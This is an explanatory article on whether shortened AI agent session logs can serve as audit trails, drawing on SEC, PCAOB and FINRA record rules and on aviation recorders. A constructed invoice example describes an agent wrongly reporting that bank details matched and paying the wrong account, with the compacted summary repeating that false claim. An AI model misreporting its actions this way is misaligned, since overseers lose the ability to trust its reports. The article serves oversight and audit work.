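# Can a trimmed or compacted AI session log serve as an audit trail?

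## What a session log contains and what shortening removes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that read files, query databases, run commands or send payments. The software that runs the agent usually saves each session to a file called the session log, which contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. These logs can reach tens of megabytes, so programs and users often shorten them by removing the tool results and keeping the conversation.

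The same file may later be the only evidence of why an agent changed a database or paid a bill. An auditor then needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which an outsider can establish who did what and on what basis. Whether a shortened log can still serve as one depends on what the shortening removed and whether the original survives elsewhere. Products differ widely on both points, and published descriptions of the same product sometimes contradict each other.

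### How a session runs and what the file records

A language model on its own can only produce text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its coding agent, uses the term "harness" for the layer that provides the model's tools and manages the text it receives. To read a file, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the output, unchanged, to the text for the model's next step. If asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, with each step depending on the output of the one before.

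One request from a user can set off many such rounds. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the harness for Codex, a rival agent, resends the conversation history with every new message. It also notes that a run's main output is often the changed code on the user's machine, but that every run ends with a message, such as a note that the agent has added a file. That message is the agent's own account of its work, so an auditor needs something to check it against.

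A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one step. Its size is limited, and Anthropic gives the limit for its recent models as 1 million tokens (word fragments). The conversation, file contents and command outputs all share this space, so a long session fills it. Most shortening is done to keep the session within the limit.

Claude Code writes its session log to disk as a text file with one JSON object, a labeled data record, per line. Anthropic says each line holds a message, a tool call or its result, a record of a request to the model, or metadata, and warns that the format is internal and changes between versions. An independent description, *Claude Code Transcript Format*, lists the fields on every line: the type of entry, a unique ID, the ID of the preceding message, the session ID, a timestamp, the working directory, the software version and the branch of the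 code. A tool output also carries a field for errors and the ID of the call that produced it, which readers need to match outputs to calls reliably when an agent sends several calls at once. Codex files have much the same structure, and lin-guanguo's *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* lists separate line types for tool calls, tool outputs and compaction entries.

People use "the log" or "the history" for three different things, which causes much of the confusion about what shortening destroys. The context window exists only for the model's next step, and the harness can leave things out of it without changing any file. The session file stays on disk so that a user can resume, rewind or branch a session. An audit log is a separate record for outsiders, with its own rules on access and retention. Canto, a Go software package, keeps these apart by storing events in an append-only log and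 deriving the model's prompt from it. It keeps approval and audit events permanently but hides them from the prompt by default. An organization without a separate audit record can show an auditor only the session file, which its makers designed for convenience.

Even an untouched session file can contain a summary where an auditor might expect evidence. Claude Code can hand work to subagents, which have their own context windows. Their tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and the main agent gets back a summary. To see the outputs behind that summary, the auditor also needs the subagent's log.

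### Three ways to shorten

The mildest method keeps only the beginning and end of a long tool output. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, applies it to outputs of more than 4,000 characters, keeping the first and last 1,500. A 40,000-character database export shrinks to about 3,000 characters, or 7.5% of the original. This works well for build logs, which tend to show the command at the top and success or failure at the bottom. But the method cuts by position regardless of content, so it can remove an account number in the middle of a supplier record as well as a progress bar.

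If the context is still at least half full after the first cut, and at least 50,000 characters of removable output remain, OpenClaw replaces each of those outputs in full with a short note saying that the content was cleared. The tool call stays, so a reader can see, for example, that the agent looked up a supplier but not what the lookup returned. OpenClaw never prunes the last three assistant turns, and it skips pruning while the context is less than about 30% full. Barazany, in *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, reports a simpler rule from an analysis of Claude Code's source code: before every request to the model, the harness keeps the five most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a placeholder. Both products remove outputs based on age and volume, so an old output that justified a payment has no special protection.

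Both of these are trimming, which follows fixed rules and leaves the remaining text in its original words. Compaction replaces a stretch of the session with a summary, usually written by a model. Claude Code automatically replaces the conversation with a summary as the context window fills. The harness then re-reads up to five files that the agent had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. Anthropic says the summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets, but that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

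A model other than the agent's own can write the summary. *Compaction*, the guide to this feature in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, gives an example in which the developer names a separate model. Inspect keeps the system and input messages and summarizes the rest. When compaction triggers again, Inspect summarizes only from the last summary onward.

OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a tutorial that is now archived, includes a sample prompt that limits the summary to 200 words and tells the model to mark uncertain facts as unverified. It lists several drawbacks of summaries, including lost details and the risk that one wrong fact will mislead the agent from then on. It also advises developers to log the summary prompts and outputs for auditability.

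The difference between a placeholder and a summary matters more to an auditor than their sizes suggest, because a placeholder leaves a visible gap while a summary replaces the evidence with fluent new text. The wording of that text doesn't distinguish what a tool returned from what the agent claimed about it.

OpenAI says its compaction service returns an encrypted item that is opaque and not meant for people to interpret. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service keeps user messages word for word and replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls and tool results with a single encrypted item. OpenAI's published sample output matches this description. It contains a user's request for a landing page for a dog-petting café, followed by ciphertext. Someone who receives only that file can read the user's request but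 can't tell what the agent did.

### Which products change the stored file

According to OpenClaw's documentation, pruning changes only what the model sees. The original tool results stay in the transcript, and OpenClaw adds a hidden marker recording the shortened view so it can restore that view after a restart. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes the transcript as append-only entries in a database, to which compaction adds summaries.

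Sources disagree about whether compaction in Claude Code deletes the original messages. ithiria894 states in *I Dissected a 70MB Claude Code Session. 97% Was Garbage* that automatic compaction rewrites the session file in place, replacing the old turns with a summary and removing the original tool results. Current official documentation suggests otherwise. Claude Code's Summarize command, which Anthropic likens to a targeted version of its compact command, keeps the original messages in the session transcript. Claude Code does not reload the summarized messages when it resumes a compacted session, but that does not mean they were deleted. *Claude Code Transcript Format* also describes a file that grows at each compaction, with the earlier segments left in place.

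Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a post on the file format at a developer's request. It wrote that Claude Code "discards the original messages" during compaction, but it also told programmers to find the real messages before the marker that compaction leaves in the file. Compaction does discard the originals from the context window, but the instruction makes sense only if they are still in the file.

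The post also suggests that the overwriting claim could have come from resumed sessions. When a user resumes a closed session, Claude Code sometimes starts a new file that begins with a copy of the old file's compaction marker and the messages after it. Anyone who opens only the new file sees a summary in place of the earlier history. In one user's collection, 62 of 825 files were such continuations.

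On this evidence, compaction in current versions of Claude Code does not overwrite the session file. Earlier versions may have behaved differently, and Anthropic's explicit assurance covers the Summarize command, not automatic compaction. Anyone who relies on this should therefore open a compacted file and check for lines before the first marker. The session file may also be incomplete. finisky's *Context Compaction in Claude Code* describes a layer that saves large tool results to disk before any compaction, and a copy of the session file alone could miss them.

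Codex resembles Claude Code here. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Session History*, describes Codex's session files as append-only, with a separate database that indexes them.

The toolkits developers use to build their own agents are riskier. OpenAI tells developers they may drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small. Its sample code also turns off storage on OpenAI's side, so the program's own list of messages may be the only copy. The 2025 tutorial includes a sample class that keeps the last few user turns and deletes older ones from the stored history on every write. In its example, a customer reports a blinking red light and then an overheating laptop, and after three more customer messages, neither report is in the history. The class has a function labeled as returning the untrimmed log for debugging, but it returns the already trimmed list.

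OpenAI's toolkit also includes a session type that compacts automatically, clearing and rewriting the history it manages. Pydantic, which makes another toolkit, says that when its tools trim, clear or summarize messages, the changes persist in the run's message history and carry forward to later steps. With tools like these, the full record survives only if the developer saves it elsewhere first.

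A full log can contain more than the model had in view when it acted. If the harness had already replaced a supplier record with a placeholder, the log still contains the complete record, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent could see it when it made the payment. OpenClaw's marker helps prevent this mistake, as do the request records that Claude Code's transcript can hold. However, when OpenClaw connects directly to Anthropic's service with an API key, the clearing happens on Anthropic's server, and OpenClaw writes a line to its own log when it occurs.

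### Deletion by age

For finished products such as Claude Code, routine deletion threatens the full record more than compaction does. Willison (2025) noted that Claude Code deletes session logs after 30 days by default, and that a user can delay deletion for 274 years by setting the period to 99,999 days. The default is still 30 days, and Claude Code now rejects any setting below one day.

However, since version 2.1.248, Claude Code keeps transcripts from the Claude Desktop and Cowork applications at any age, except in cases such as when an organization's managed settings fix a retention period. A user can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. An organization that wants to keep transcripts can use a hook, a script that Claude Code runs when a session ends, to copy each one to an archive. Anthropic's servers are not a long-term substitute, because Anthropic also gives 30 days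 as its standard retention period for commercial customers, and some financial rules require records to be kept for years.

OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* also describes a default cutoff of 30 days, after which the program archives lasting conversations and deletes only disposable automated ones. It removes the sessions of isolated scheduled runs from its store after 24 hours, but transcript archiving still applies to them. When an agent exceeds its disk budget of 10 GB, OpenClaw first deletes the oldest archives of reset and deleted sessions. As a last step, it permanently deletes some archived sessions, so a transcript can disappear even if it was never pruned.

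### A trimming tool in detail

The developer ithiria894 also built the Claude Code session distiller, which does change the stored file. *My Claude Code Sessions Hit 70MB. So I Built a Distiller* explains that the log of a four-hour coding session had grown to about 70 MB. When the developer resumed the session the next day, old tool outputs and screenshots took up half of Claude's context window, and Claude began to forget recent remarks. The distiller keeps the conversation word for word and applies a fixed rule to everything else, without calling a model.

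| Material | What the distiller keeps | The developer's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File reads | Nothing | The file is still on disk |
| Shell commands | First 5 and last 5 lines of output | Shows the command and whether it succeeded |
| File edits | Path, and 200 characters each of the old and new text | Enough to recall what changed |
| New files | Path, with a preview of head and tail | Same as for edits |
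| Subagent reports | Up to 2,000 characters | They contain worked-out findings |
| Screenshots | Nothing | They show an outdated screen |
| The model's reasoning | First 200 characters | Preserves the grounds for a decision |

These rules are sensible for resuming work, but the first is poor for an audit because rereading a file returns its current contents, not what the agent saw. The agent may have edited the file since. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, but it doesn't track changes made by shell commands, and by default it deletes the snapshots after about 30 days.

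The distiller went through four versions. The early ones tracked only the name of the latest tool call, so when the agent sent three calls at once, they applied the rule for the last call to all three outputs. This could strip a command's output as though it were a file read, with no error message. The developer fixed this by matching each output to its call by ID. Version 2 also removed too much, reducing the log to 5.3 MB, and the developer settled on 7.1 MB in version 4, a reduction of 90%.

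Before it changes anything, the distiller copies the original into a backup folder with an index of what it kept and removed. It then adds a note with the backup's location for Claude at the top of the shortened session. The user can continue from the shortened session and consult the backup for the full record. In the developer's own test of how much the shortened session retained, the losses were mainly in debugging details.

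The published size figures conflict. The post on dissecting the session says that repeated metadata, such as the session ID and working directory on every line, takes up about 54% of the file, or 38 MB. Later it estimates 150 to 200 bytes of repetition on each of 15,000 lines, which comes to 2 to 3 MB. The other post lists about 4 MB for metadata and tool calls combined, 43 MB for tool results, and 22 MB for screenshots.

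The lower figure is much more plausible than 38 MB. At 200 bytes a line, 38 MB of repeated metadata would take 190,000 lines. Version 1 of the distiller also got the file down to 7.2 MB without stripping the repeated metadata, which is unlikely if there were 38 MB of it. The difference matters because if the larger figure were right, more than half of the reduction would be harmless removal of duplicates, whereas under the lower figure nearly everything the distiller removes is tool output and images.

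### The same ten lines, in full and shortened

ithiria894 defends stripping file reads by quoting a remark about an agent that reads 847 lines of code and then states in one sentence how the program handles logins: "that sentence is the knowledge." The sentence is often enough for continuing the work, but this defense assumes that it is correct, which an auditor has to check.

In a constructed example, a company's agent is told to pay a supplier's invoice if its bank details match the supplier record. The details on the invoice have been changed, but the agent writes that they match and pays it. In the table, the trimmed version has a placeholder for every tool output. The compacted version shows what remains if someone keeps only the summary and the messages around it, with a dash marking each removed line.

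| Line | Type | Full record | Trimmed | Compacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Metadata | Session ID, start time, model, available tools | Same | Same |
| 2 | User's instruction | Pay invoice 4471 from Northfield Paper if its bank details match our supplier record | Same | Same |
| 3 | Tool call | Read invoice 4471 | Same | Summary of lines 3 to 9: "Checked invoice 4471 against the supplier record. Details match. Paid $18,400, reference P-88213." |
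| 4 | Tool output | Invoice for $18,400, payable to the account ending 7720 | [output removed] | – |
| 5 | Tool call | Look up supplier Northfield Paper | Same | – |
| 6 | Tool output | Supplier record of 6,200 characters; in the middle, the bank account ending 3158 | [output removed] | – |
| 7 | Agent's message | Details match. | Same | – |
| 8 | Tool call | Pay $18,400 to the account ending 7720 | Same | – |
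| 9 | Tool output | Payment accepted, reference P-88213 | [output removed] | – |
| 10 | Agent's message | Invoice 4471 is paid. The bank details matched the supplier record. | Same | Same |

A reader with the full log can find the error by comparing lines 4 and 6. The trimmed log still shows where the money went, because the account number is also in the tool call on line 8, but it no longer shows which account the company had on file. An auditor could look up the supplier today, but if someone has since changed the supplier's record to the new account, the payment will look correct.

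Keeping only the head and tail of long entries would do little better here. Under OpenClaw's thresholds, the short invoice on line 4 would stay whole, but the supplier record would lose its middle, including the bank account number. A reader would then have nothing to compare the invoice's account number with.

The compacted log omits both numbers and contains the agent's mistaken claim twice, once in the summary and once on line 10. Compaction does not have to produce this result. The summarizing model had line 6 in its input, and a better summary might have included the mismatch, which would have made the compacted log more useful than the trimmed one. But a reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether the model checked line 7 against line 6 or just repeated it.

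## Which records financial rules require to be kept

Two record-keeping duties in finance are relevant to agent logs. A securities firm must keep its own business records, such as trades, payments and letters from customers. An outside auditor who gives an opinion on a company's accounts must keep the papers that support the opinion. Neither duty covers everything an agent's tools return, and auditors don't have to copy most of the documents they inspect.

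### What a broker-dealer must keep

The main US rule for securities firms is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A companion rule, 17a-3, lists records these firms must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long they must keep those records and requires them to keep other documents too. The table below gives the parts most relevant to agents. It draws on the government's online text of the two rules, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (Rule 17a-4) and *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (Rule 17a-3).

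| Record | Minimum retention |
| --- | --- |
| Blotters (daily records of all trades and of all cash and securities coming in or going out), ledgers, customers' account ledgers | 6 years |
| Memoranda of customers' orders, executed or not, and copies of trade confirmations | 3 years |
| Originals of business communications received, and copies of those sent | 3 years |
| Bills payable and receivable, bank statements, written agreements | 3 years |
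| Calculations of net capital (the firm's financial cushion) with their working papers, and internal audit working papers | 3 years |
| Compliance manuals, with all revisions | Until 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports produced to review unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months, or production on request |

Whether a tool output belongs on this list depends on what it contains. One agent log could hold a customer's email and an order confirmation next to hundreds of file reads that the rule doesn't mention. The rule also doesn't require a firm to keep every copy of a record, so a firm whose order system already keeps the order memorandum has no obvious need to keep it again in the agent's log. If the log holds the only copy, however, Claude Code's default of deleting sessions after 30 days would fall far short of even the shortest retention period in the table.

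The rule in the last row comes closest to letting a firm discard an output that it can reproduce. A firm doesn't have to keep its reports on unusual account activity if it can promptly generate them when a regulator asks. If a change to its computer system in the past 18 months prevents it from reproducing a report in the original format, it can run the report on the new system and explain each change that affected the report. If it can't reproduce the report at all, it must supply the parameters it used at the time.

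This permission is much narrower than the session distiller's rule that file reads can be removed because the file is still on disk. The SEC wrote its permission for one kind of report, and the firm has to rerun that report on historical data.

### Write-once storage and the alternative

A firm that keeps its records electronically must also protect them from alteration. Until 2023 it had to use write-once storage, or WORM ("write once, read many"), which prevents anyone from changing or erasing a record until its retention period ends. The SEC adopted an alternative in October 2022. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide for small firms, the change took effect on January 3, 2023, with compliance due by May 3. Firms can use either method, or one for some records and the other for the rest.

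The SEC's reasons, given in the Federal Register (2022), were that many firms kept a write-once system only to satisfy the rule and worked on a second system that they updated constantly. SEC staff usually didn't ask for the write-once copies either, because records from the working system were easier to retrieve, but they did ask when they suspected that someone had altered a record. People could likewise read an agent's shortened working copy and check the full record when they have a reason to doubt the short version.

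Some commenters wanted a looser standard requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC rejected this because it concerns how a firm designs its system and doesn't set a specific, testable result. Under both write-once storage and the new alternative, the firm must be able to produce a modified or deleted record in its original form, which can be tested. This is also a good test for a shortened agent log, even where the rule doesn't apply.

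### Applying the four elements to a trimmed log

The alternative requires a complete, time-stamped audit trail with four elements. Suppose the company in the earlier invoice example is a broker-dealer, and the agent's log holds its only copy of the invoice from Northfield Paper. The invoice is a bill payable, so the firm must keep it for three years. A trimming program then replaces the invoice with "[output removed]".

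The first requirement is that the audit trail include all modifications and deletions, even of part of a record. A placeholder left where an output was removed partly meets this requirement. A program that keeps only the head and tail of a long output deletes the middle, so it would have to record each cut. A summary is worse than a placeholder or a shortened output because it may not even show how many outputs it replaced.

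The rule also requires the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record. The timestamps in Claude Code's log are for the original messages and outputs, so the trimming program would have to add the time it removed the invoice. The SEC intended this requirement to cover automated actions as well as human ones, so it applies even when a harness trims without anyone asking.

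The trail must also identify the individual who made the change, "if applicable". The SEC added those words after a commenter pointed out that an automated process often makes the change. If an employee runs a trimming tool on a saved log, the trail would have to identify that employee by name or unique identifier. When the harness trims the log automatically, there may be no individual to identify, although a firm would be wise to record the program and its version.

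The last element is any other information needed to keep the trail authentic and reliable and to re-create the original. The trimmed log fails this requirement because the firm can't produce the removed invoice, even with perfect notes about who removed it and when.

The firm could recover the invoice from the session distiller's backup. But an ordinary folder doesn't prevent edits or deletions, so the firm would have to keep the backup in write-once storage or a system with an audit trail. OpenClaw's pruning leaves the stored transcript intact, so the risk there is that OpenClaw later deletes whole sessions.

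Rule 17a-4 also requires the storage system to check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, to have a backup or some other redundancy, and to export records in a form that people can read. A firm that kept only the encrypted item from OpenAI's compaction service couldn't meet the last requirement.

### The limit on drafts and interim versions

The audit-trail requirement applies only to records that the rules already require firms to keep. The SEC's original proposal would have required firms to be able to re-create "interim iterations" of a record as well as the original. Commenters asked when the audit trail had to begin, and one objected that a system can't always reproduce every version of a record that has changed many times. The SEC removed the phrase and explained in the Federal Register that the audit trail covers the final required records, but not drafts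 and iterations that the rules don't otherwise require.

Its example is the blotter. A firm's system may update the underlying information all day as trades come in, but the rule requires a daily record, and the firm needs an audit trail only for that record. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes the same limit with the same example.

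This is a strong argument against reading Rule 17a-4 as a duty to keep every tool output. Much of an agent's log consists of searches that found nothing, failed commands and calculations the agent later redid, which resemble those updates during the day. The SEC also said it didn't intend the audit-trail requirement to create new recordkeeping duties.

The limit excludes only drafts that no other paragraph requires, so an intermediate output from an agent's run can still be a required record. An order memorandum must show any modification or cancellation of the order, and the firm must keep the memorandum even if the order never went through. If an agent enters an order, changes the price and cancels it a minute later, the firm must therefore keep a record of the change and the cancellation, although nothing was bought or sold. For net capital calculations, the rule explicitly requires the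 working papers as well.

### What an outside auditor must keep

Outside auditors of US public companies follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, covers the auditor's working papers, which are the written basis for the auditor's conclusions. The standard doesn't tell the audited company what to keep, so it applies directly to an agent's log only if the log is part of the auditor's own file.

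Above all, an audit file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand the work. It must show which procedures the auditors performed, when and how extensively, as well as the results, the evidence they obtained and their conclusions. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters. If someone later questions whether they did the work, an oral explanation alone isn't enough.

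The trimmed invoice log would do badly on this test because it keeps the agent's conclusion but not the evidence that contradicts it. The test was designed for auditors' files, but it is reasonable to apply it to any log meant to help an outsider understand a decision.

Auditors must keep the file for seven years, normally counted from the date on which they allow the company to use their report. They also have to assemble the final file soon after that date. The deadline used to be 45 days and is now 14, with a phase-in by size of audit firm:

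- Firms that issued audit reports on more than 100 public companies and other issuers in 2024 must meet the 14-day deadline for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024.
- All other firms must meet it for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

For companies whose fiscal year is the calendar year, the shorter deadline first applies to smaller audit firms in their audits of 2026, which they will report on in 2027. It already applied to larger firms for 2025. These dates are easy to get wrong because a separate set of amendments to AS 1215 takes effect on December 15, 2026.

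After the deadline for assembling the file, auditors may not remove anything from it. They can add material if they record the date, the reason and the preparer's name. An audit firm that kept an agent's log in its file could therefore trim the log only before the deadline, and only if the finished file still passed the experienced-auditor test.

### Auditors rarely have to copy what they inspect

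AS 1215 requires auditors to identify the documents they inspect, but to keep abstracts or copies only of significant contracts and agreements. In the PCAOB's examples, an auditor can identify a sample of checks by listing the check numbers, and a sample of every 40th invoice by naming the sales journal, the first invoice and the interval. The SEC separately requires auditors to keep some correspondence and other documents.

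"Invoice 452" is good enough for a professional auditor because it leads to a document that should stay the same and that the company has its own reasons to keep. A trimmed log also identifies what the agent looked at, but an entry such as "look up Northfield Paper" is a less reliable reference, since an employee or a fraudster can change the supplier's database entry the next day.

The auditor's file must also include the result of the inspection. A log that followed the same approach would replace the 6,200-character supplier record with a line giving the record's version and the bank account it contained. A reader could still find the mismatch from that line, which trimming by age or position can't produce.

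Such references also depend on someone else keeping the documents. If a company trims its only copy of an invoice from an agent's log, an auditor who recorded the invoice number can no longer use it to find the invoice.

### What FINRA has said about AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, publishes a yearly report on what it has seen at its member firms. In the 2026 report, FINRA (2025) included a section on generative AI for the first time. It advised firms to monitor their AI tools, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", and suggested recording which version of a model they used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes this advice as significantly more specific than the previous year's.

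FINRA listed auditability among the risks of agents because complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track what agents do and decide. In a separate passage on managing technology, it listed log retention among the effective practices it had seen. It said there that firms choose what to keep according to compliance requirements, business needs and the type of data, so it was not advising them to keep everything.

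FINRA states that its report creates no new legal requirements and that readers shouldn't infer a duty to adopt the practices it describes.

In its oversight report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026, FINRA warned that agents working with little or no human validation bring risks that "limited auditability" may worsen (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It suggested safeguards including detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down. The share of member firms that reported using generative AI had doubled in a year to 25%.

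"Activity logs" seems to describe what an auditor needs better than "prompt and output logs" does. A firm could store every prompt and final answer but have no record of the payments an agent made in between. A detailed activity log would have to include the tool calls but could omit their full outputs.

Almazora also reports that FINRA suggested keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A firm that did so would avoid most of the recordkeeping problem, because orders and payments are among the clearest cases where an agent's log could contain a required record.

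### The dispute over agent activity

Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) noted in July that neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether a prompt or its output is a record under Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4. It also cites a June KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were already piloting agents. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers, who said that existing duties generally apply whether a human or an AI system did the work. Practitioners mostly seem to accept this, but they disagree about the material between the request and the result.

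Some commentators want financial firms to treat nearly all of an AI session log as required records. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* advises firms to log intermediate tool calls, data fetches and decision pathways, and to keep these logs under Rule 17a-4. The law firm argues that no one can reconstruct what the system did from a record of its outputs alone.

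Comma Compliance's *Are LLM tool calls business records?*, from a vendor with a commercial interest in the answer, makes a similar case with an example. To email a client, an agent takes performance data from the portfolio system, reads the client's contact details, retrieves a template, drafts the text and sends the message. The chat transcript contains the user's request and the draft. It doesn't show the three lookups or the send in a form an examiner could use, so the firm has only the AI's description of what happened.

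The example is convincing about evidence, and it matches what happened to the trimmed and compacted invoice logs, but it is weaker as a legal argument. The firm must keep the email, but it could do that in its email archive. Rule 17a-4 would also cover the template lookup only if the lookup counted as a business communication, the only category in the rule broad enough to include tool calls generally. The rule's examples of communications are memoranda between offices, sales scripts and certain recorded phone calls, all of which people wrote, spoke or read. A database's reply to a program doesn't fit easily with these examples, although no regulator has ruled out counting it as a communication.

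Archive Intel, another vendor, argues that commentators read FINRA's sentence about prompt and output logs too broadly. The sentence appears in a passage on how firms govern their own AI systems, alongside testing and checks for bias, and it doesn't turn an adviser's prompts into client communications. This is the better reading, because FINRA wrote "may include" and stated that the report creates no new requirements. But prompts could still be records under Rule 17a-4 itself.

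Lawyers who advise firms on this tend to say that whether an AI output is a record depends on how it is used. In the discussion *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), Craparo says that an output may be a record if it is evidence of a compliance process, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. Craparo adds that firms keep the final version of most kinds of record, but have to keep communications even when these aren't the final word on a subject. If a conversation with an AI tool is a communication, being a draft probably wouldn't exempt it.

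The rules apply most clearly to customer chatbots. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI*, explains that a chatbot's answers may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on who receives them, and that each category carries review and retention duties.

It is harder to tell whether firms must keep records of internal AI use. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical compliance officer who asks ChatGPT to draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the responses. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise the officer. Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep their compliance manuals and all revisions to them, but it doesn't mention the notes used to write them. The recordkeeping charge would probably depend on whether asking ChatGPT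 for a draft counts as a communication or is more like a web search.

Cooley, a law firm writing about the separate recordkeeping rule for investment advisers, warns that keeping everything in response to this uncertainty is not the cautious choice. It says transcripts that no rule requires give examiners more to scrutinize and don't count toward compliance. This is a fair point about legal exposure, but a firm that deletes the transcripts also loses its own means of finding out what its agent did. According to Diana and colleagues, some firms compromise by leaving conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Microsoft's ordinary business software, outside the write-once archive, with a longer retention period so that they have the material if a regulator wants it.

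The narrow reading fits the text of Rule 17a-4 and the SEC's explanation of it better than the broad one. But there is no ruling about agents, and an SEC or FINRA statement on what counts as a communication could overturn the narrow reading.

### Where a tool output is itself a required record

On the narrow reading, a broker-dealer can go through an agent's tasks one by one. "Yes" in the table means the firm must keep the content of the output. This requirement matters for the agent's log when the firm doesn't already keep that content elsewhere.

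| What the agent does | Must the firm keep what the tool returned? |
| --- | --- |
| Enters, changes or cancels a customer's order | Yes, for the terms, times and price that belong in the order memorandum |
| Completes a trade or moves cash | Yes, for the details that belong in the daily blotter |
| Reads an email from a customer about the firm's business | Yes, as an original communication received |
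| Sends a business email or answers a customer | Yes, for the message as sent; a tool's bare "sent" receipt is less clear |
| Calculates the firm's net capital | Yes, including the figures that serve as working papers |
| Looks for unusual activity in customer accounts | Yes, for any report it produces, unless the firm can reproduce the report on request |
| Pays one of the firm's own suppliers | Yes for the invoice; probably not for the supplier lookup |
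| Reads program code, searches the web or retrieves a template | Generally no |

Trimming would be most likely to make a firm break the rule in the net capital row. A harness that removes the oldest outputs first would start with the figures an agent looked up at the beginning of a long calculation, and the rule requires the firm to keep those figures as working papers.

If a broker-dealer's agent made the $18,400 payment from the invoice example, the firm would have to keep the invoice and record the payment in its blotter, but those two records would match. The fraud shows up only against the supplier record, which lists an account ending in 3158, and no paragraph of Rule 17a-4 names such a record. Unless the supplier database kept its own history, the firm could comply with the rule, trim the output containing the supplier record, and have nothing left to show that the agent had paid the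 wrong account.

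## How aviation treats original recordings and filtered data

A broker-dealer's recordkeeping duties depend on the kinds of document it handles, so they may not cover the supplier record that would explain a wrong payment. Aviation recorders, by contrast, are meant to help investigators find out why an airplane crashed. US rules set what an airliner must record, how far its equipment may process a signal before recording it, and what the airline must do with the recordings after an accident. The limits on processing are the closest precedent for trimming an agent's log. Researchers have noticed the resemblance between flight recorders and agent logs, and named one logging system Agent Flight Recorder.

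### What the two recorders capture

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder stores sound, and its flight data recorder stores measurements. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 parameters for the data recorder, including altitude, airspeed, rudder position and the forces pilots apply to the controls. An airliner built in 1995 must record at least the first 34, and one built in 2005 must record at least the first 88. The last three apply only to Boeing 737s and concern the rudder system, which investigators blamed for two 737 crashes in the 1990s.

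The rules also set a range, an accuracy and a sampling interval for each parameter. Recorders sample some parameters once a second or less often, and fast-changing ones four or more times a second. They do not record what happens between samples.

The voice recorder picks up radio traffic and everything audible in the cockpit. The Federal Aviation Administration rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators use engine noise to work out engine speed, and clicks and warning sounds to time events. The first voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. Later ones hold two hours and record over the oldest sound when the memory is full.

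The flight data recorder stores only the items on a published list, and the cockpit voice recorder discards its oldest audio, in the same way that OpenClaw and Claude Code clear old tool outputs.

### Flight 587 and the filtered rudder data

On November 12, 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 took off from New York's Kennedy airport and flew through the wake of a Boeing 747. The Airbus's tail fin broke off, and the plane crashed into a residential area, killing all 260 people on board and 5 on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, published its findings in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer, American Airlines Flight 587* (2004). It attributed the loads that broke the fin to the first officer's "excessive and unnecessary rudder pedal inputs" (quoted in FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere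 of calm to be effective*).

To reach that conclusion, investigators had to establish how the rudder had moved in the last seconds, but the recording was misleading because the airplane's equipment had filtered the rudder signal before it reached the recorder. The FAA wrote in the Federal Register (2010) that the NTSB spent significant time and resources trying to re-create the movements of the controls. The poor data delayed the investigation and added uncertainty about the cause. The NTSB had found filtered signals in several other investigations.

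The recorder also lacked pedal loads, which weren't among the measurements chosen for the airplane. Early in the inquiry, Flight International reported the NTSB's warning that, without this data, investigators might never establish whether the pilot had caused the rudder movements. The NTSB eventually attributed them to the pilot. The missing pedal loads were an obvious gap, whereas the filtered rudder values looked like ordinary measurements. Similarly, a placeholder in an agent's log makes it obvious that content is missing, while a summary can look like an ordinary entry.

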